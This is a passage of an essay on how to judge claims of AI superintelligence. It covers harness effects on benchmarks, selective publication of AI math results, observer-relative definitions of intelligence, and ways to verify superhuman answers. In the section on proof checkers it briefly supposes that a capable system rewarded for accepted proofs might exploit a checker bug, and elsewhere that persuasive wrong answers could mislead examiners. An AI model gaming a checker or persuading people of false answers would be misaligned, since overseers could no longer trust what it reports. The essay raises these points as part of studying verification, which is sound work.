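The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with 49 per cent fewer where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting. So a longer hidden search can't explain the 99.9 per cent score. The more likely explanation is that the model no longer had to work out each game again from its notes.

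OpenAI had already found this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra are consistent with its finding.

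Other harnesses do add search. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard, reached 99.95 per cent in a harness that let it run code. The model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. ARC Prize's human testers also could not run code, so a fair comparison would have to allow it for both the testers and the model, or for neither.

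Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests models under equal conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players remember what they were thinking one move ago. It is a mistake to compare a score from one harness with a score from the other, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including the site's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness.

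### Counting the failures

Selective publication is harder to detect than a change of harness. The mathematician Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that announcements often omit the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and the overlap with earlier literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and their benchmark also counts failures.

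It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. An answer counted only if it was a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

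Adamczewski and Bloom also tried Astra again, less systematically, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all the attempts, it solved 5 problems. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The benchmark figure of 2 also depends on the budget, because Astra disproved a third conjecture in that run but spent $405 on it, too much for it to count. That problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". An announcement of that disproof alone would have been spectacular, but readers would have learned nothing from it about the other 67 problems.

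Astra's successes were uneven across the conjectures it attempted repeatedly. It solved one in six attempts out of six and another in four out of four. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three, so repetition helped there. On 56 of the remaining conjectures, it made 172 attempts without a single success. We can't tell whether its chance of solving those is zero or just small. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, there would still be an 18 per cent probability that all 172 failed.

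The score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a good argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result whose ordinary proof took 18 pages and whose Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by people as well as by AI. Many of the solutions came from a batch of manuscripts that OpenAI released that month. The batch contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Two days after the release, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI was withdrawing preprints from the batch (cited in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

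Even if only a few of the papers are wrong, 372 is another count of successes given without the number of attempts. If the system tried 400 problems, it is remarkably reliable. If it tried 40,000, it solves about 1 per cent of them. It would still be extremely useful in that case, but it probably wouldn't solve a given problem that a mathematician brought to it.

### What people had already done

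On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version of the proof in Lean.

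International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem. Then roughly 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern different equations, but such a rumour can still narrow a search by suggesting which problems can now be solved. The mathematician Martin Hairer said that everyone had expected this to be the next Clay problem solved, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).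 People had therefore done much of the work that made the problem solvable, and they chose when to attempt it. There were also rumours about the proof's origins, but OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026).

When OpenAI announced the proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR reported that mathematicians believed it was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof for the *forced* problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. This need not conflict with OpenAI's claim, because the official problem statement allows such a force in a proof of breakdown.

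People also disagreed about how much credit an AI system deserved for a discovery in biology. Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, September 2026). A research group in Copenhagen said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026). If the group is right, some of the optimisation behind the discovery happened before Claude was involved. How much depends on what the group shared, since a hint about where to look would leave Claude far more to do than a nearly complete description would.

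*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an "AlphaZero Test", suggested by the mathematician Peter Sarnak, in which a theorem prover has to decide the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. This would help to show what a system can do without earlier human work. But a comparison with people does not need to be this strict, because human mathematicians also learn from books and papers. It is enough that both sides start with the same earlier work.

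### Where the system ends

A columnist in ITWeb asks whether the intelligence that people praise is in the model alone or in the arrangement that makes its performance possible. In most of these cases it is in the arrangement, but the performance is still real. If a model, a harness and a checker together solve a problem 99.3 per cent of the time, the combined system has that ability, however bad the average attempt is. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to ASI, so 10,000 agents could in principle qualify as ASI together even if none of them would alone.

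The comparison group has to grow with the system, though. Comparing 10,000 agents with one mathematician would be misleading. The agents ran for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours in total, and a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in as many. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but a whole research field is clearly a better comparison than an individual.

Unlike a checker inside the system, selective publication doesn't help to solve the next problem. If 1,024 people each predict ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, but that person still has an even chance of being wrong about the eleventh. Disclosing how results were produced and selected can therefore undermine a claim of superintelligence to the extent that the claim rests on selective publication. Otherwise, the claim becomes one about the larger system that includes the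 hidden search and checking.

It is reasonable to count everything the next task would require as part of that system. This usually includes the checker, the harness and the computing budget. If people must also pick a promising problem each time, or supply four years of laboratory findings, they are part of the system too. The ability then belongs partly to a human organisation, and calling it *artificial* superintelligence would be wrong even if the results were superhuman.

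None of the larger systems in these cases has shown superintelligence. They succeeded at games with fixed rules, at mathematics that a computer can check, and at a piece of biology research to which people may have contributed a great deal. They fall short because their range is narrow and, on the Erdős conjectures, their success rate is low, not because they searched. If a system with its checker and its budget beat large groups of experts at almost everything, and we then learned that it had made 5,000 attempts at each task, we would know how much work the results took, but the system would still have beaten the experts.

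Ben and Clara may both be right because they are describing different systems, not for the reason the observer view proposes. Ben means everything that produced the printout, including two weeks of computing, while Clara means what the model can do in a single attempt. The two systems have different success rates, and Ben and Clara would agree on each rate if they measured it.

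## Definitions that name their observer

Even if Ben and Clara agreed on every success rate, Clara could still predict more about the machine because she knows more about it. Several definitions use this difference, defining intelligence, or something close to it, by what a particular onlooker can predict, correct or learn. These definitions can still be tested. If the onlooker is Ben, for example, Clara can ask him for predictions and check whether they come true.

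### Predicting the winner but not the moves

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who said that writers face a problem whenever they consider "the creation of intelligences greater than our own". An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would think of, because anyone who could would be equally clever.

The same problem arises in chess. Weaker players can predict Garry Kasparov's moves only when they are forced or obvious. If they could predict every move, they could play those moves themselves and be as good as he is. Calling Kasparov brilliant may then seem only to record our ignorance of what he will do next.

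Yudkowsky answers this worry in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He imagines Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, because in any position he would guess the move that looked best to him, whoever was playing. But he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a prediction about the result, and it would be wrong if the game ended in a draw or a win for Mr. G.

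His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. For that, he has to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads. If the friend were secretly taking him to a party, the prediction would fail, however well the friend drove.

*Vingean unpredictability* is the combination of steps an observer can't predict and a result he can. The predictable result matters because noise is unpredictable too. Suppose Ben gives Kasparov's four likeliest moves probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and over many positions his percentages are accurate. Suppose also that a program picks its moves at random using Ben's percentages. Ben is as uncertain about the program's next move as about Kasparov's, but he should expect Kasparov to win easily,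 because the program will keep choosing moves that Kasparov would recognize as bad.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the chance that the ball goes left or right at each point, you can calculate where it will end up, but knowing a probability for each of Kasparov's choices doesn't tell you that he will win.

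We could test this by asking Ben to predict the next move in 100 positions and the winner of 20 games. If he does badly on the moves and well on the winners, the player has Vingean unpredictability relative to him. A grandmaster might predict the moves much better, in which case the player would have less Vingean unpredictability relative to the grandmaster. Ben and the grandmaster could each check the other's score.

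The printed proof meets only half of this definition. Ben couldn't have predicted its steps, but he also hadn't predicted that the machine would find a proof. If it failed on 200 other theorems, he would have had little reason to expect it to prove this one. An ordinary chess program would meet the full definition for most observers, so meeting it shows only that a system is better than the observer at a task whose goal the observer knows.

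### Errors that an onlooker can correct

Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, has a stricter test. Its article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two properties, each relative to an observer and within some domain. A system has *epistemic efficiency* relative to you if you can't predict the direction of its errors. It has *instrumental efficiency* relative to you if its strategy serves its own goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of.

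An efficient system can still make mistakes. Arbital's *Superintelligent* gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. A superintelligence might get the number wrong, but you shouldn't be able to say beforehand that its estimate will be 10 per cent too low. If you had a good reason to expect that, the superintelligence could have found the same reason and adjusted its estimate. Similarly, share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

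The idea is easy to test on forecasts. The *Brier score* takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), squares it, and averages over many forecasts. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster says 70 per cent for events that happen 85 per cent of the time. The expected score is

0.85 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.15 × (0 − 0.70)² = 0.150

An onlooker who has noticed this changes each 70 to 85 and gets

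0.85 × (1 − 0.85)² + 0.15 × (0 − 0.85)² = 0.1275

The onlooker can predict the direction of the forecaster's average error, so the forecaster is not efficient relative to that onlooker. The remaining 0.1275 is not evidence of inefficiency, because the onlooker can't tell which events will fail to happen.

The onlooker has to make the correction before the outcomes are known, and needs enough evidence for it. If 17 of the last 20 events forecast at 70 per cent had happened, that could easily be luck, because an accurate forecaster would see 17 or more about 11 per cent of the time. Luck would not plausibly explain 170 out of 200.

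Someone who has never seen the record can't make the correction, so the same forecaster may be efficient relative to him. Showing him the record would change that without changing the forecaster, which is the kind of dependence on knowledge that the observer view describes. But both onlookers can agree that the forecaster is efficient relative to one of them and inefficient relative to the other, and anyone can measure the 0.0225 difference between the scores.

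Noise fails this test too. If a forecaster announces a random percentage before each toss of a fair coin, nobody can predict the percentage, but once the forecaster has said 90, everybody knows that it is too high.

Instrumental efficiency works similarly for actions. Arbital says that an ordinary player should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient. If a move looks like a blunder to her, she should conclude that she has missed something. The Go program KataGo stops being efficient relative to a player who learns to trap its ring of stones, because she can then find better moves for it than the ones it plays, at least in those positions. It may still be efficient relative to the other members of her Go club.

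Arbital uses the test to argue that companies are not superintelligences. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires a bad chief executive or corrects some other mistake. Many investors had known about the mistake for years, but it persisted because they couldn't make money by correcting it. This is good evidence that companies aren't efficient relative to their investors, but it shows that they aren't superintelligent only if superintelligence requires efficiency.

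An unsigned comment on the same page disputes the importance of that requirement, arguing that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them, because a system can matter a great deal without being smarter than people in every way. An example using the Brier score, where lower is better, supports the objection. Suppose a machine forecasts events, half of which happen. It gives half of the events a 90 per cent chance, and 95 per cent of those happen. It gives the other half a 10 per cent chance, and 5 per cent of those happen. Its expected score is 0.05. An onlooker who knows only that half of all the events happen would say 50 per cent each time and score 0.25. The onlooker could score 0.0475 by changing the machine's forecasts to 95 and 5 per cent. The machine therefore isn't efficient relative to this onlooker, but it is far better at forecasting,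 and the onlooker can improve on it only by starting from its answers.

A reply on the page defends efficiency partly as a quick check on arguments. If somebody says a very capable AI would pursue its goal in a certain way, and you can think of a better way in five minutes, the AI probably wouldn't do what they say. That is a sensible use of the idea, and it doesn't require efficiency to be part of the definition of superintelligence.

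### Surprising but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considers what a system produces over time, whereas efficiency concerns its errors. The paper calls a system *open-ended*, from an observer's perspective, if the sequence of things it makes is both novel and learnable.

The system makes a series of artefacts, such as inventions, proofs or ways of playing Go. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the *loss*, a measure of how bad that prediction is, and let E mean the expected value. The two conditions are

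- *Novelty:* for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- *Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning now, there will always be a later artefact that is harder to predict than any before it. Learnability means that seeing more of the series makes any given later artefact easier to predict. Both conditions hold if, for example, the loss is T − t, where T is the artefact's position in the series and t is the number of artefacts the observer has seen. After ten artefacts, the eleventh has a loss of 1 and the fifteenth a loss of 5. After fourteen, the loss for the fifteenth has fallen to 1.

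Hughes and colleagues use a television to show why novelty and learnability are both needed. If it shows uniform random noise, it fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing new to learn. If somebody keeps switching it to a channel with an arbitrary new pattern, the observer may keep being surprised, but it fails on learnability, because past channels don't help to predict the next one.

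Observers can disagree about whether a system's output is novel and learnable. In one of their illustrations, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien who knows far more about flight finds nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable.

Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective "given any fixed observer", so people can prove theorems about it and run experiments. They suggest measuring how well humans predict a system's output. This seems right, except that no finite experiment can show that something more surprising will *always* come later. They therefore allow a time limit. They call AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world, open-ended with a time horizon of about a month, because it kept producing new abilities for about that long in training before the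 novelty began to level off.

They also leave open whether all "reasonable" observers would eventually agree. One proposal is to count an observer as reasonable if its predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses. Such observers would come to agree, but the agreement might be uninteresting, because an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power that had seen enough of a program's output would be surprised by very little except chance. It might then find hardly any program open-ended, including ones that would keep human scientists busy for centuries.

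They argue that ASI requires open-endedness. An ASI can by definition do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so an ASI must be capable of it too. This follows almost from the definition if the range of tasks includes making discoveries indefinitely. But if the range is a fixed list, a system that had stopped learning could outperform everyone on it without producing anything increasingly novel.

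The argument also depends on who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues point out that an average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, because its style becomes too strange to follow. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended relative to that player, although it plays better than ever. An oracle that knew perfect play would never find AlphaZero novel. Similarly, an ASI whose work nobody could follow would fail the learnability condition for every human observer. Open-endedness *relative to humans* therefore can't be a requirement for every ASI. It is better understood as a requirement for an ASI that people can learn from, which Hughes and colleagues also want for safety reasons.

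### Agents and devices

In the definitions so far, the observer is somebody who makes predictions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) replaces this person with a calculation. It starts from Dennett's idea that we can explain a system by its mechanism or by its goals, and compares how well each explanation fits the system's behaviour. A *device* explanation gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an *agent* explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best achieves it.

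A falling stone is easier to explain as a device than as an agent with goals, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A mechanical description of the neural network that suggests moves in AlphaGo would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

The observer has a set of device explanations and a set of agent explanations, each with a starting probability. If the two sets begin with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

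P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent explanations together gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanations, the triangle reacts to its last move and whatever is in front of it. In the agent explanations, its goal is to reach a particular balloon, though it can make some mistakes. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities the researchers report.

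| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | about 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | about 12 to 1 |

Both kinds of explanation did badly on the random walk, so the 12 to 1 odds mean only that the device explanations did slightly less badly.

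In another run, the verdict depended on what the observer assumed about agents. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away to another. An observer who allows for an agent changing its goal concludes that the triangle is an agent, at odds of hundreds of trillions to one. If the observer assumes that an agent never changes its goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. Both observers saw the same path and calculated correctly. Clara could work out either verdict without sharing the assumption behind it.

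This definition is about agency, and many agents are not very intelligent. It is useful here because it makes dependence on the observer something a computer can calculate. More evidence usually makes the observer's starting probabilities matter less, but it doesn't help if the observer has left out the right explanation, as the observer who assumed fixed goals did.

Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, defines intelligence itself relative to an observer, as how long that observer perceives a thing to survive in a simulated world such as the Game of Life. Suppose the observer can distinguish five states of the thing, including "absent", and four states of its surroundings, which makes 20 combinations. If the thing survives for more than 20 further steps and then disappears, some combination must have occurred twice. Frosini proves that, if the surroundings behave predictably,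 the thing will at some point seem to react differently to the same situation. So a simple observer will see anything intelligent enough as inconsistent. Survival is an odd measure of intelligence, since a sequoia outlives a person, and Frosini has to choose the simulated world carefully to avoid such results.

### From one observer to everyone

"Efficient relative to Ben" describes a relation between a system and Ben. "Efficient relative to every human and every human group" doesn't depend on which human is asking, just as the fact that nobody in town can pick a lock doesn't depend on who tries it. According to Arbital, a system with both kinds of efficiency relative to all of humanity, in all domains, is almost surely superintelligent.

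This removes most of the advantage a system gets from hiding its search. Ben may be unable to predict how the machine will fail, but Clara has the logs, and she is one of the humans. If she can predict that it will fail whenever it has no proof checker, the machine isn't efficient relative to every human, and Ben would have to agree.

Groups have to be included because people can combine what they know. Suppose Ben has noticed that a forecaster of wheat harvests ignores spring rainfall, and Clara has the rainfall figures. Neither can correct the forecasts alone, but together they can.

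A comment on Arbital's page tries to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task, but the proof has two gaps. The comment assumes that a superintelligence corrects any bias it knows about and is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. It concludes that if a person could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. But a superintelligence could be better at predicting errors in general and still miss some that a person would catch. Definitions that require superiority only in "virtually all" domains would also allow a superintelligence to be poor at predicting its own errors.

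People also know things that the system has had no chance to learn. You know what you had for breakfast, so you could correct almost any machine's estimate of it. If the definition is taken literally, nothing could be efficient relative to every human in every domain. Arbital's comparison with the stock market suggests a solution because it covers only people without private information. The test has to give the system whatever information the people are using.

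### Later observers, AI tools and easy domains

"Every human" might include people who haven't been born yet. A statistician in 2126 might see an obvious bias in a forecaster that nobody can correct today. If future people count, we can't establish efficiency now, because we can't ask them. But if we count only living people, a system could stop being efficient when somebody publishes a better theory, even though the system hasn't become any worse. Dating the claim solves most of this. "Efficient relative to everyone alive in 2026" will still be true or false in 2126, and people then can judge it as well as we can, provided they don't use later knowledge to make the corrections.

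AI tools raise a similar problem, because an observer who may use a copy of the system can often improve on it. If the average of ten of the system's forecasts is more accurate than a single forecast, a person with access to the system can beat the single forecast without knowing anything about the subject. It would be fairer to compare her with a system that is also allowed ten attempts. An observer could also use a rival company's AI to find errors, but the contest would then be between two machines. Anyone who calls a system efficient therefore has to specify which tools the observers may use, just as they would have to specify the comparison group for a benchmark.

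A system can also be efficient in a domain that leaves almost no room for skill. A forecaster who says 50 per cent before every toss of a fair coin is efficient relative to everyone on Earth. So is anyone who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, which many children can do. Even a system that exactly matched the best person or group in every domain would be efficient relative to all people and groups without surpassing the best at anything.

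Arbital deals with this by requiring that, in every cognitive domain, a superintelligence be either better than all humans by a significant margin or *optimal*, meaning that doing better is impossible. At noughts and crosses, for example, it would only have to play perfectly, even though a careful child could still draw against it.

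## Testing a system whose answers people cannot check

A computer can confirm that a program plays noughts and crosses perfectly by going through every possible game, but nobody can check a peace plan or the diagnosis of a new disease that way. If a system knows more than every examiner, an examiner who disagrees with it may have found a mistake or missed something, and one who agrees may have been misled by a clever argument. AI systems have already been more persuasive than debate champions, so a persuasive wrong answer could get a better mark than a correct one.

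In *The Flat Curve Society*, the programmer Steve Yegge writes, "Superhuman means unverifiable." He compares judging such a system to interviewing a job candidate who is smarter than you and claims expertise in a field you know nothing about. He calls the limit the *discernment horizon*, which depends on the hardest answer you can judge. He says that everyone has one, and that past some level of capability nobody alive could verify a model's output.

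*Relative Superintelligence* (Pesce, 2026) takes up the slogan and adds that checking leads to a regress. We could ask a stronger AI to check a weaker one, but if both surpass people at everything, we would need a still stronger AI to check the checker, and so on. If Yegge and Pesce are right, the capability view has a problem, because tests would stop detecting superintelligence just when a system acquires it.

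### Producing, understanding and checking

The slogan conflates three abilities: producing an answer, checking it, and understanding how it was found. Suppose you want two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. Finding them by trial and error takes a while, but if somebody suggests 83 and 97, you can check the answer in a minute. You don't need to know that she found them by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). So you can check an answer even if you could not have produced it and don't understand how someone else did.

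An answer can be far easier to check than to produce. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a well-chosen thousand-digit number, but a phone could check the factors almost instantly. A machine that found them would be superhuman at factoring, yet anyone could verify its answers by multiplication. The regress would never start, because checking the answers wouldn't require a superior mind.

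A month after the first paper, Pesce (2026) made a similar distinction in *Limits of Truth*. He argues that mechanical checking works however capable the producer is, but that people may no longer be able to understand what has passed the check or judge whether it was worth wanting. Superhuman answers are therefore unverifiable only when somebody has to understand them in order to check them. How much that matters depends on how many questions can be checked another way.

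### Games and contests

The rules of a game determine who wins, regardless of what observers think of the moves. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol, expert commentators thought it was probably a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players now study the move.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can easily see who won a game of chess but can't say which of a superhuman program's moves were good. A winning record can also hide a weakness that no opponent has yet exploited, as it did for the Go program KataGo. The record also compares a system only with the opponents it has played.

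### Forecasts settled by events

Forecasting comes closer to the broad judgment people expect of a superintelligence, and forecasts can be scored against what happens. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, notes that questions about the future also resist contamination, because nobody can train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus forecasting tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, while people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a ship. Entrants earned more points the closer their forecasts were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner,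 estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

This is good evidence that AI can forecast at the level of skilled people, and no judge had to understand the winner's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that AI forecasts better than everyone, because the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head contests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems roughly level with elite human forecasters on a separate benchmark.

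Luck also takes a long time to average out. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70 per cent, and one forecaster always says 70 while another always says 60. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.21 against 0.22, but after 50 independent questions the second would be ahead about 22 per cent of the time. The expected lead would take about 340 questions to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

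Forecasts of distant events are even harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecaster gave a probability of 7 per cent within five minutes. That answer is easy to understand, but nobody can check it for years. Even in 2040, the outcome will be little help in judging the forecast, because if infections haven't halved, forecasts of 1, 7 and 20 per cent will all look reasonable.

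### Proofs checked by software

Software can check a proof written in Lean, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Similar software has verified a proof that human experts could not fully check. The Kepler conjecture holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales submitted a proof to a leading journal in 1998, and according to Pesce, twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that spent a decade putting the proof into a form that software could check, and in 2014 the software verified it.

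A proof checker is a program, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. A very capable system might discover such a bug if its developers rewarded it for getting proofs accepted. Pesce therefore overstates the case in saying that nothing can outsmart a proof checker because it has no mind to manipulate. Running each proof through several checkers written by different people would make accepting a false one much less likely.

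A more serious limit is that the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Suppose somebody asks a machine for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the formal version omits "positive", the machine can answer 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker will accept this answer, even though it isn't a counterexample to the theorem.

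People can usually catch mistakes in a formal mathematical statement, because it is far shorter than the proof. For example, comparing OpenAI's formal Navier–Stokes statement with the official problem takes much less work than reading the proof. A safe power station would be much harder to define formally. An AI could write a definition and prove that a design meets it, but engineers would still have to notice anything the definition left out.

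### Experiments and working devices

Yegge's own practice counts against his slogan. He keeps a collection of programming projects that AI models have failed to complete, and retries them whenever a new model comes out. One was the part of his computer game that players see and use. Every earlier model he tried had failed at it, but he found Claude Fable was doing very well. He could see the difference by looking at what the program did, without being a better programmer than the model.

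Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. They could still tell that it worked, because they could compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. If a machine designed a drug that no chemist understood, a clinical trial could still show whether it cured people.

A trial measures only what its designers thought of measuring, though, and only while it lasts. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and a trial gives it to 3,000 people, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of them will be harmed. Likewise, a program can run perfectly for a year with a security flaw that nobody has exploited. These tests are much better at confirming that something does its job than at ruling out hidden faults.

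### Consistency checks

Fluri and colleagues proposed testing a model on questions whose right answers nobody knows by checking whether its answers fit together as correct answers must. For example, if a model assigns Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup, it must assign at least a 50 per cent chance to Argentina getting through the group stage. If it assigns 40 per cent instead, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although nobody can yet tell which.

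Fluri and colleagues tested whether Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays at a superhuman level, gives consistent answers. Rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to a position without pawns or castling, so Leela should give it the same score. They generated 200,000 such positions. In 0.6 per cent of them, the scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In another position, Leela recommended a move, but after that move was played, its estimate of that side's chance of winning fell from 68 per cent to zero. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

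A chess novice could recognise these as errors. They don't show that Leela is worse than people at chess, since human players make far more mistakes. Failing a consistency check therefore proves that a system makes errors, but the system may still be superhuman.

Later researchers measured the inconsistency of forecasts by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election that one of them must win. You could sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out $1, whoever wins. Economists call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. The forecaster also isn't epistemically efficient relative to you, because you know that the two forecasts add up to more than 100 per cent. Changing both to 50 per cent would improve the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.25, whichever party won.

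In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's returns on various shares, putting each question in a separate session. They calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. This profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model and 20 cents for the least consistent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. The two findings need not conflict, because the methods differ and Andrews and Sarkar show that results can change a great deal with how researchers ask the questions.

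Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and built a set of 3,000 checks on forecasts about events up to 2028. Researchers can run these checks long before they know the outcomes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also made it more consistent, without any training for consistency.

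The link is weaker in the other direction. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues used related questions to correct a model's forecasts. The corrected forecasts did better on the targeted checks, but not on other checks or in accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting inconsistent forecasts. In the table below, a negative number is an improvement, and "inconsistency" means that the probabilities of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen, do not add up to 100 per cent.

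| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to use the reasoning behind each forecast | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Arithmetic adjustment to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
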